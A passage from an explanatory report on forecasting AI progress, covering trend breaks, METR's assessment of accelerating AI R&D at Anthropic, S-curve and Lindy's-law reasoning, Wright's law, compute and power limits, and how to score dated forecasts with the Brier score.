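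It is easy to mistake a one-time jump for a change of slope, and a forecaster who does so will project dates that are much too early. Suppose a quantity doubles every year for two years, with one extra doubling all at once at the midpoint. A straight line fitted to the whole period gives 1.75 doublings a year, although the rate before and after the jump is exactly one. To separate the two effects, an analyst has to fit a line that allows both a jump and a change of slope, which requires several observations after the break.

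An acceleration can also be temporary, moving the trend forward without changing its long-run rate. For example, *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that reinforcement learning was rapidly catching up with pretraining, the first and until then much larger stage of training, and that the acceleration would end once it had caught up. In total, the acceleration would bring the long-run trend in time horizons forward by less than a year.

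The growth rate of a total can rise even when none of its parts accelerates. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the example of AI companies' combined revenue, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold pace in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the total's growth rate moved towards tenfold, which it cannot exceed unless a company speeds up.

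Something similar may have happened to AI capabilities. According to nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a comment thread begun in 2024), the slope of the ECI frontier roughly doubled in 2024 because the slope for OpenAI's models did, and those models then set most of the records. Anthropic's models showed no break that year but had one of about the same size in late 2025. On this reading, each company has sped up once, and the frontier has also sped up only once.

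### Progress at Anthropic

METR examined the late-2025 break at Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent more than eleven weeks on the work, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing.

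The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This interval excludes an unchanged rate, but Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Adding models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR's overall judgement was that 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising, though the team was not unanimous.

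A slow period before the break would also inflate the ratio. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow until October 2025, or if its early scores understate what those models could do, part of the apparent acceleration is a return to normal. METR's baseline is not especially short, however. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the assessment found Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

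Unreleased models are the best evidence that the slope changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone could be explained by a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview, with progress otherwise continuing at the old pace. The internal models kept improving steeply after that step, which is hard to explain with a single jump. Including them also raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

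There may also have been a jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, refitted METR's chart with a jump at Mythos followed by a new slope. The new slope was 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if the change came ten weeks later. These are informal fits to a few points with wide error bars, and dprkay allows that the whole pattern could be noise. Even so, part of the factor of 1.9 depends on whether the analyst allows for a jump. METR's line rises by about 29 points a year. If the acceleration was only a jump, the rate should now fall back to about 15 points a year, and another year of models should be enough to reveal a difference that large.

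Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but outsiders can't check how much the hidden data strengthen them. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

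An earlier case gives some reason to take the missing data seriously. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. Measurements of this kind are not precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

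The cause affects how long the faster rate might last. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. If AI assistance is the main cause, the faster pace could persist or increase. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic was late to large-scale reasoning training, OpenAI had already been through the same change, and there is no built-in reason for it to repeat. The published data fit either account. They make a change of slope at Anthropic likely but don't establish that the slope has doubled.

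### The fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI's figures cover a narrower quantity, pretraining loss (or log-perplexity), which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. In November 2026 OpenAI published this figure for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

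The factor of seven is less certain than the break itself. The analysts had to estimate the break's date from the data, and the early slope is so close to zero that a small error in it changes the factor a lot. The factor would be five if the loss had been falling by 0.032 a year, and 13 if it had been falling by 0.012. METR later gave a range of about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The factor is high largely because OpenAI's pretraining had barely improved before the break. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

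Mowshowitz also lists some doubts about the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into the pieces a model predicts, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published series may not correct for that. This change can't explain a break in 2026, because it came two years earlier. The set of test code is also small, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact.

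A more serious alternative is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied a backlog of research all at once. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research, and the model's date matches that of the break. If this account is right, the loss will keep falling quickly until the backlog is used up, then more slowly, and the long-run rate will have changed much less than sevenfold.

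Anthropic's loss curve gives this account some support. Kaplan (2026) published the curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss had kept declining in the earlier years, when OpenAI's was relatively flat. The two companies measured loss on different data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. A modest speed-up at a company whose loss was already falling suggests that part of the change is general and part is specific to OpenAI.

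Overall capability did not show a matching break either, as the ECI and METR's own capability index both stayed on trend in early 2026. In a note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its research reports, three of its researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, and that progress in this can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly moves. Capability had risen earlier with little change in loss. GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). A trend break in one measure is therefore poor evidence of a break in the other, and a standing rate for loss is a poor guide to time horizons.

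The old rate of 0.022 a year no longer describes OpenAI's loss. But with about nine months of data since the break, a lasting change and a catch-up of two years would look much the same.

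## How long a trend can be expected to last

A longer record would show whether OpenAI's faster rate was a catch-up, but not how long the trend will continue. To estimate that, forecasters have to add an assumption to the data. Some assume that growth follows a curve with a ceiling, and others estimate how much longer the trend will last from how long it has lasted so far. The hardest approach is to work out what causes the growth and how long those causes can last.

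### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

An S-curve describes growth that starts out exponential and flattens as it nears a ceiling. In an epidemic, for example, cases multiply while almost everyone is still susceptible, then slow down as the virus runs out of people to infect. The standard version, also called a logistic or sigmoid curve, is

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t_m))),

where L is the ceiling and r is the initial growth rate. The date t_m is the inflection point, when the quantity is at half its ceiling and rises by the largest amount per year. The growth rate at any moment is

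r(1 − y/L).

When a logistic series reaches a hundredth of its ceiling, its growth rate is only 1% below the initial rate, and its level is 1% below a pure exponential. At a tenth of the ceiling, both gaps are 10%. Even at the inflection point, the level is only a factor of two below the exponential, which is about the size of error that METR regards as typical for a single time horizon estimate.

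The table shows three series that start at 1 and initially double every year.

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 6 | 60 | 64 | 64 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 970 | 31,728 | 32,768 |
| 20 | 999 | 511,857 | 1,048,576 |

After six years, the series with the lowest ceiling is 6% below the other two, and nine years later it is more than 30 times smaller.

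An analyst can try to calculate the ceiling from the slowdown so far. If the current growth rate is g, rearranging the formula gives L = y/(1 − g/r). The ceiling is 100 times the present level if growth is at 99% of its initial rate, but only ten times if growth is at 90%. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 leaves the rate uncertain by about 20% in either direction, so the data fit both a ceiling five times the current level and no ceiling at all. METR does not fit a logistic curve to its time horizons, both for this reason and because it has seen no sign of a slowdown.

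Small changes in method can also make a trend look as if it is approaching a ceiling. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted curves from becoming too extreme. The correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. A series that had reached a fifth of its ceiling would also be 20% below its exponential trend.

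### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) that the slowdown might already have begun. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models on METR's old task suite, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (released by OpenAI in November 2025). The fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they posted the paper. The models released just before and just after that date had time horizons of roughly 90 and 110 minutes. Since an S-curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, the fit implies a ceiling of a little over three hours.

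The result depends heavily on how the fit measures error. METR minimises squared errors in the logarithm of the time horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the time horizon itself. Overestimating GPT-2's horizon of about two seconds by a factor of two is then an error of about two seconds, while missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by 10% is an error of almost 14 minutes. When these errors are squared, the GPT-5 error counts about 170,000 times as much.

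The curve therefore depends almost entirely on models released from late 2024 onwards. Their time horizons had risen by roughly the same number of minutes each month, as in the middle of an S-curve. METR's measurement errors are roughly proportional to the time horizon, which favours a logarithmic scale. Raw time would be a sensible scale if the errors were about the same number of minutes for every model.

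The choice of scale also affects the comparison between curves. The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. But only the S-curve was fitted to minimise this error, and it has three adjustable parameters to the exponential's two. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that differences in fitting method made such comparisons unfair.

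They also proposed a model in which a time horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. In their fit, the language-model curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning curve would pass its own in June 2026. On this view, a new technology can take over just as an old one flattens, so a series of S-curves looks like one long exponential. If so, the trend lasts only as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving.

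A theorem in the paper describes growth when no new S-curves are added. The product of k S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points starts out growing at k times the rate of a single curve. Its growth rate then falls by about one curve's rate each time a curve passes its inflection point, until it reaches zero. Growth can only slow down in this simplified version, though it can also speed up in the fitted model, which switches on the reasoning component only for models trained to reason.

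Ge and colleagues offered this as an alternative to continued exponential growth, not as a rigorous forecast. They considered both plausible and said that data alone could not rule out either. They tested each curve on the same data they used to fit it, and their assumption that the two abilities multiply still needed checking.

The single S-curve failed quickly. In December 2025, METR had already published a time horizon of about 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 on its old task suite. That was above the implied ceiling, but the measurement was too uncertain to rule the ceiling out. On 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the paper appeared, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart. Cotra reported that the model's time horizon after the March correction was about 12 hours, with an interval starting at 5.3 hours. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, which raised GPT-5's time horizon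 by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage brings it to about 5.2 hours, still just below that interval.

The model with two S-curves took longer to test, because its projection stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattened. METR found no such flattening in its November update. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A forty-hour week is about twelve times the ceiling that the single S-curve implied.

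Scott Alexander put the paper at the top of a list of premature S-curves in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that all exponential growth eventually flattens, but points out that it need not flatten when someone happens to analyse it. However, the failure of one proposed ceiling does not show that there is no ceiling. An S-curve with a ceiling of a few thousand hours would fit the same record, and nobody could yet tell it from an exponential.

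### Estimating remaining life from age

When a forecaster knows nothing about what drives a trend, Alexander recommends assuming that it will continue for about as long as it already has. People call this Lindy's law, after a New York delicatessen where comedians discussed how long their colleagues' careers would last. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a mathematical version in 1993.

Gott's argument assumes that an observer arrives at a random moment in the life of whatever they are observing. Let t be the trend's age and T its total lifetime. The fraction of its life that has already passed, t/T, is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The trend lasts at least r more years if T is at least t + r, which means that t/T is at most t/(t + r). The chance of this is

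P(at least r more years) = t/(t + r).

By this reasoning, a trend has a 50% chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. Gott had reasoned the same way at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the wall was eight years old. He gave it a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later. The range is much wider at higher confidence. A seven-year-old trend has a 95% chance of lasting between two more months and 273 more years.

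Alexander dates the current era of AI progress to 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is then

2/(7 + 2) = 22%.

But several tests suggest that AI's rate of progress changed in 2024. If the trend is dated from that change, it is only two years old, and the chance that it ends within two years is 2/(2 + 2) = 50%. For the further acceleration at Anthropic in late 2025, which is little more than a year old, the chance of ending within two years is almost two thirds. All three figures come from the same formula, which can't be used to choose between the starting dates.

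The 22% also depends on what "about as long again" means. In Gott's formula, a trend's median remaining life equals its age, but the average is infinite because the formula leaves a substantial chance of extremely long survival. Alexander states the law in terms of the average. Squaring the formula makes the average remaining life equal to the age. The chance of lasting r more years is then (t/(t + r))², and the chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within two years rises to 40%. Both versions are Pareto distributions, the family Alexander assumed, and someone who knows nothing about the process has no reason to prefer either one.

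Gott's rule assumes that we observe something at a random moment in its lifetime, which is often false. He excluded weddings, since guests know they are seeing a marriage at its beginning. Similarly, people tend to ask how long a trend will last when something prompts them to, such as a sudden speedup in progress or alarming bills.

Ordinary knowledge can override the rule too. The rule gives an 80-year-old a 67% chance of living to 120, which anyone who knows how long people live would reject. The physicist Carlton Caves made this kind of objection to Gott. According to the formula, the yearly chance of ending falls as a trend gets older, but for a trend that uses up something finite, such as money or electricity, that chance should eventually rise. Alexander would partly agree, since the essay recommends the rule only for cases of true ignorance and says that understanding the process is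 better.

A trend can also end by speeding up, as the seven-month doubling time did. If the current rate has a 50% chance of ending within two years, the chance that AI progress slows in that time is therefore below 50%. Astral Codex Ten argues that people who expect AI to stop short of some level should either present a model of its causes or explain why they reject Lindy's law. That demand is reasonable, but it applies equally to people who expect the trend to reach that level.

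### Wright's law and the growth of production

The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed one of the oldest causal models of technological progress in 1936, after studying the cost of building aeroplanes. Wright's law holds that the cost of a unit falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number ever made, doubles. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by producing. In logarithms,

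log cost = constant + ω × log(cumulative production),

where ω is negative. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate, cost also falls at a steady rate, and Wright's law looks exactly like Moore's law applied to cost. The yearly change in log cost is then ω times the yearly growth in log cumulative production. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed out this relationship in 1979, and it holds well for most of the technologies in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*. The figures below follow from that study's estimates.

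| Technology | Yearly growth in cumulative production | Fall in cost per doubling of production | Yearly fall in cost implied | Yearly fall in cost measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 79% | 44% | 39% | 39% |
| DRAM | 89% | 38% | 35% | 36% |
| Solar panels | 37% | 23% | 11% | 11% |
| Wind turbines | 43% | 5% | 2.5% | 3.7% |

The two laws give different forecasts once production stops growing exponentially. For solar panels, with cumulative production growing at 37% a year, the total ever produced equals about 2.7 years of current output. If factories kept producing at today's level, the cumulative total would double in 2.7 years, double again in another 5.3, and take almost 11 more for the next doubling. Under Wright's law, the price would still fall by about 11% in the first year, but by only about 3% in the tenth. A forecaster who extended the old yearly rate would see the trend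 break, even though each doubling of cumulative production still lowered the price by the same percentage.

The hindcasts gave Wright's law only a slight advantage over Moore's law, even though its forecasts used actual later production figures, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. It did somewhat better at the longest horizons, but few forecasts reached that far. The two laws performed similarly because cumulative production is much smoother than yearly production, since one bad year hardly changes the total. For primary magnesium, for example, growth in yearly production had a standard deviation of 0.63 in logarithms, compared with 0.21 for growth in cumulative production. For most technologies, cumulative production grows at a nearly steady rate, so the data can't show whether it or the passage of time drives costs.

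The evidence doesn't settle whether higher production causes costs to fall. Lower costs also raise demand, so part of the correlation may come from falling costs increasing production. Other researchers found that costs kept falling exponentially in fields where experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. Moore's law is simpler and about as accurate for a forecast that assumes business as usual. Wright's law is more useful when there is reason to expect production to change, provided that production does cause the fall in cost.

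### Solar power and processor speeds

Solar power grew rapidly for far longer than official projections implied. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected 244 gigawatts for 2030, which required growth of about 12% a year. Capacity actually grew by about 40% a year and passed 244 gigawatts in 2016, 14 years early. A chart by the energy researcher Auke Hoekstra, which Astral Codex Ten discusses, shows that the IEA repeated the error in edition after edition of its annual *World Energy Outlook*. It kept projecting that yearly installations would level off at about their latest value, but installations kept climbing.

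The IEA presented these as scenarios that assumed certain government policies, not as its best guess of the future. But many readers used them as forecasts, and the assumptions left out the feedback between production and cost. Each doubling of cumulative production went with a 23% fall in the price of panels, and cheaper panels brought in more buyers. Anyone who expected installations to level off needed a reason for this feedback to stop, such as a shortage of materials or sites, and no such constraint was close to stopping it in 2009.

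Growth in processor clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second, slowed sharply after 2004. Intel's fastest chips went from 100 megahertz in 1994 to 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004, doubling about every two years. In 2001 the semiconductor industry's roadmap projected about 11.5 gigahertz for 2010 and almost 29 for 2016. Intel's fastest desktop processors were still below 4 gigahertz in 2010, and in 2024 they reached 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts. That is less than one doubling in 20 years, whereas at the old rate they would have reached about 2,700 gigahertz.

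The trend had depended on Dennard scaling, a relationship that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974. If engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor k, it switches k times faster. It also uses k² times less power and takes up k² times less area, so a chip full of the smaller transistors gives off no more heat than before. Dennard scaling broke down in the mid-2000s because voltage could not keep falling. At very low voltages, transistors leak current even when they are switched off. Without lower voltages, higher speeds meant more heat than a desktop computer could remove.

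The break was easier to foresee from power use than from clock speeds themselves, which gave little warning. Intel's 100-megahertz Pentium used about 10 watts, and its 3.8-gigahertz Pentium 4 used up to 115. Perfect Dennard scaling would have kept power use constant for a chip of the same size. In February 2001, Intel's Patrick Gelsinger warned that if designs kept following the trend, chips would produce as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor by 2005. The number of transistors per chip kept growing because adding transistors did not require higher clock speeds.

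Lindy's law would have implied that continued growth was likely in both cases. Solar production had been growing for more than 30 years in 2009, so the rule implied at least an 81% chance that the trend would last seven more. Clock speeds had been rising for 30 years in 2001, so the rule implied only a 12% chance that the trend would end within four years, but it did. Two cases can't show whether such probabilities are accurate, since trends with a 12% chance of ending should sometimes end. But in both cases, studying the causes of the trend gave better information than knowing only its age.

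### The inputs behind AI progress

The same reasoning applies to AI, whose progress depends on computing power, the money and electricity to provide it, and better algorithms. A standing rate for AI ability is therefore partly a claim that these inputs will keep growing.

The most obvious limit is money. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, over 60% more than the year before, though some of this spending had nothing to do with AI. If their spending kept growing at that pace, it would pass a tenth of US GDP around 2030. The growth could stop sooner if revenue disappoints, or last longer if AI makes the economy grow much faster.

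A calculation based on electricity gives a similar date. A 2025 report by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated that the power needed for the largest training runs was growing by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 a year and would reach 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. If the largest run needs 10 gigawatts that year and the requirement grows 2.5-fold annually, a single run would need as much power by 2034 as the entire United States now uses, about 470 gigawatts on average. The trend therefore has to slow before then. More efficient chips and training at several sites can postpone power shortages at any one site, but they can't sustain this kind of growth for decades.

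A limit on compute would slow AI progress without necessarily stopping it, because algorithms also improve. Suppose, for illustration, that training compute grows fourfold a year and that better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as effective every year. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year, or about 3.6 doublings. Suppose also that the time horizon doubles every four months, and that its rate of doubling is proportional to that of effective compute. If training compute stopped growing, algorithms would still provide about 1.6 doublings a year, and the time horizon would double about every nine months. If algorithms improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, and the time horizon still doubled every four months before compute stopped growing, the doubling time would lengthen only to a little over six months.

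This calculation treats algorithmic progress as independent of compute, which may be too optimistic. Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, and some algorithms may improve results only at a larger scale. A limit on compute could therefore slow algorithmic progress as well.

The boost from reinforcement learning may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicted that growth in time horizons, then about tenfold a year, would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on compute. If compute for reinforcement learning grew tenfold a year while total compute grew fourfold, its share would rise from 4% to 62% in three years. After that, compute for reinforcement learning could grow hardly any faster than the total. Moore argued similarly in 1975 that designers had nearly used up the gains from clever design.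 The AI slowdown has not appeared so far. The doubling time of 3.6 months that Faisal reports for November 2026 is still equivalent to tenfold growth a year, but the forecast period runs through 2027.

AI may meanwhile be increasing one of the inputs to its own progress, research labour. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which more capable models do more research, which produces still more capable models. If each improvement makes the next one easier or larger, progress could accelerate even if compute stays fixed. But if experiments run short of compute, additional research labour will achieve less and less.

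Davidson thinks METR's assessment of Anthropic rules out the strongest version of this objection, because progress had roughly doubled in speed, largely through AI labour, without hitting a compute limit. It doesn't rule out a later limit, which Davidson had always found more plausible. Mowshowitz likewise emphasises that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This supports a claim that no end is now in sight, but it can't show how far away an end might be, just as transistor counts could not be used to predict that clock speeds would stall.

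The trend could also continue on METR's tasks while slowing in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated time horizons with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If the time horizon for internal work doubled every 130.8 days, as it did on METR's tasks, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of less than two years. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied, so the gap was widening.

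Naam attributes much of the gap to benchmarks that favour tasks with a clear right answer. The comparison is limited because it uses time horizons converted from the ECI instead of direct measurements and includes hardly any data from Anthropic. Four months is also a very short period for estimating a rate. Even so, the internal figures measure something closer to what most people want to forecast, but no one has yet published a long enough series of them to estimate a reliable rate.

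## Scoring forecasts that name a date

A forecaster who chooses a rate and assumes it will last can predict the date of a result. After that date, other people can check the forecast if it was specific enough.

### What makes a forecast scorable

To score a dated target, a judge needs a measure with a fixed definition, a source for settling the outcome, a deadline and a probability.

The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, is unusual in publicly grading its own forecasts. By its 2026 edition it had graded 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half. A hit rate doesn't account for how likely each forecast was when it was made, so 48% would be remarkable for a list of long shots, even though someone who predicts only near-certainties can reach 100%.

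One of the nine new forecasts in the 2026 edition is "AGI 2027", meaning that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive that year. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) points out that the forecast does not define AGI, so it is unclear what would make it correct. Lee contrasts it with LEAP, a forecasting panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. LEAP's definition requires AI to outperform the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median date is 2050. Without a definition for the first forecast, it is impossible to tell how much of the 23-year gap between the two comes from different meanings of AGI.

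Scoring even a carefully worded forecast can require judgment. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. One of the harder tasks was to write a paper that a top mathematics or computer science journal could publish. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people told Cotra that the agents could not explain their results well enough to write the paper. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra's review of the ten forecasts, grades this one as ambiguous but beaten in spirit. Two AI models that helped with the grading gave different verdicts on whether AI could yet organise a child's birthday party.

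### The Brier score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the usual score for probability forecasts in 1950. For a question with a yes or no answer it is

(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

Suppose Cotra's deadline had been mid-August. Three of the five likely tasks were achieved or probably achieved, and each scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. The other two score 0.8² = 0.64 each. If none of the five harder tasks counts as achieved, each of them scores 0.2² = 0.04, and the average is

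(3 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 + 5 × 0.04) / 10 = 0.16.

If the mathematics paper counts as achieved, its score rises to 0.64 and the average for the whole record rises to 0.22, which is more than a third worse.

The Brier score rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is q, the expected score for stating p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster cannot expect to gain by exaggerating. The second term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so forecasting skill cannot reduce it.

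A median alone is almost useless for this kind of scoring, because it amounts to a 50% chance of reaching the stated figure and scores 0.25 whatever happens. Cotra's January median for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. Planned Obsolescence (2026) also gives a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Cotra therefore gave an 80% chance of reaching 15 hours, a 50% chance of reaching 24 and a 20% chance of reaching 40. If the final figure is 30 hours, the three scores average 0.11, and if it is 60 hours, they average 0.31. METR's November results put recent models at about a working week, very close to the 40-hour threshold, but used different tasks from those used in January, so the score may depend on which task set counts.

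### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose every event in a series has a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster knows this and always says 70%, while another always says 50%. The better forecaster has a 30% chance of getting the worse score on any single event. After ten independent events, the worse forecaster is still ahead 15% of the time, and the two are tied 20% of the time. Their scores differ by 0.04 on average, and it takes about 84 events for that difference to reach twice its standard error.

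Forecasts about one technology are rarely independent. If n outcomes each have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent outcomes. With a correlation of 0.5, 15 outcomes are worth 1.9 independent ones, and even a thousand would be worth less than two.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of programming problems. Superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting other subjects.

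| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
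| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

All five forecasts were too low, but they are not independent evidence. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, and Todd often chose numbers halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. The fast trend continued. If it had faded, many of the forecasts would probably have been too high. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may still turn out too high.

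The FrontierMath forecast of 32% by the end of 2026 scores well as a deadline target but poorly as a best guess. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025, so AI met the target a year early. As an estimate of the level at the end of 2026, 32% was far too low. The gap between 32% and 94% is easier to judge in odds, the ratio of successes to failures, because a percentage cannot go above 100. A score of 32% is odds of 0.47 and 94% is odds of 15.7, about five doublings higher.

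### What a hit or miss says about the rate

In November 2025 an observer might have thought it equally likely that the time horizon would double every 196.5 days or every 88.6 days. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the time horizon would reach 22 hours by the end of 2026 at the slower rate and 124 hours at the faster one. The table assumes that the error in the final measurement has a standard deviation of one doubling, and shows how three possible targets would change the observer's mind.

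| Target for the end of 2026 | Chance of a hit at the slow rate | Chance of a hit at the fast rate | After a hit | After a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 45% | 99% | 2 to 1 for the fast rate | 60 to 1 for the slow rate |
| 52 hours | 11% | 89% | 8 to 1 for the fast rate | 8 to 1 for the slow rate |
| 100 hours | 1.5% | 62% | 43 to 1 for the fast rate | 2.6 to 1 for the slow rate |

A hit on the 24-hour target would barely help distinguish the two rates, since the slower rate would also have produced a hit almost half the time. The 52-hour target is midway between the two projections on a logarithmic scale, so either a hit or a miss would be informative. A dated target meant to test a rate should be one that the rival rate would probably miss.

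### Breaking down a miss

On a logarithmic scale the causes of a miss add up. Measured in doublings,

log₂(actual value / forecast value) = a + (r′ − r)t + J + M.

Here a is the error in the starting level, r′ and r are the actual and forecast numbers of doublings a year, t is the number of years, J is the size of any one-time jump and M is the effect of changes in the measure. Ordinary shocks add to the error. A single missed value gives only the sum of these effects, which is how Moore could miss a level by half with a forecast rate only 10% too high.

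A wrong starting level can shift a forecast date a lot, even when the rate is right. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give it up. Its simplest model uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers' work, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, the doubling time is five months and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for today's uplift is 1.04, from a METR study that METR thought was biased downwards. Starting from 1.04 with the same doubling time moves the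 date to spring 2030.

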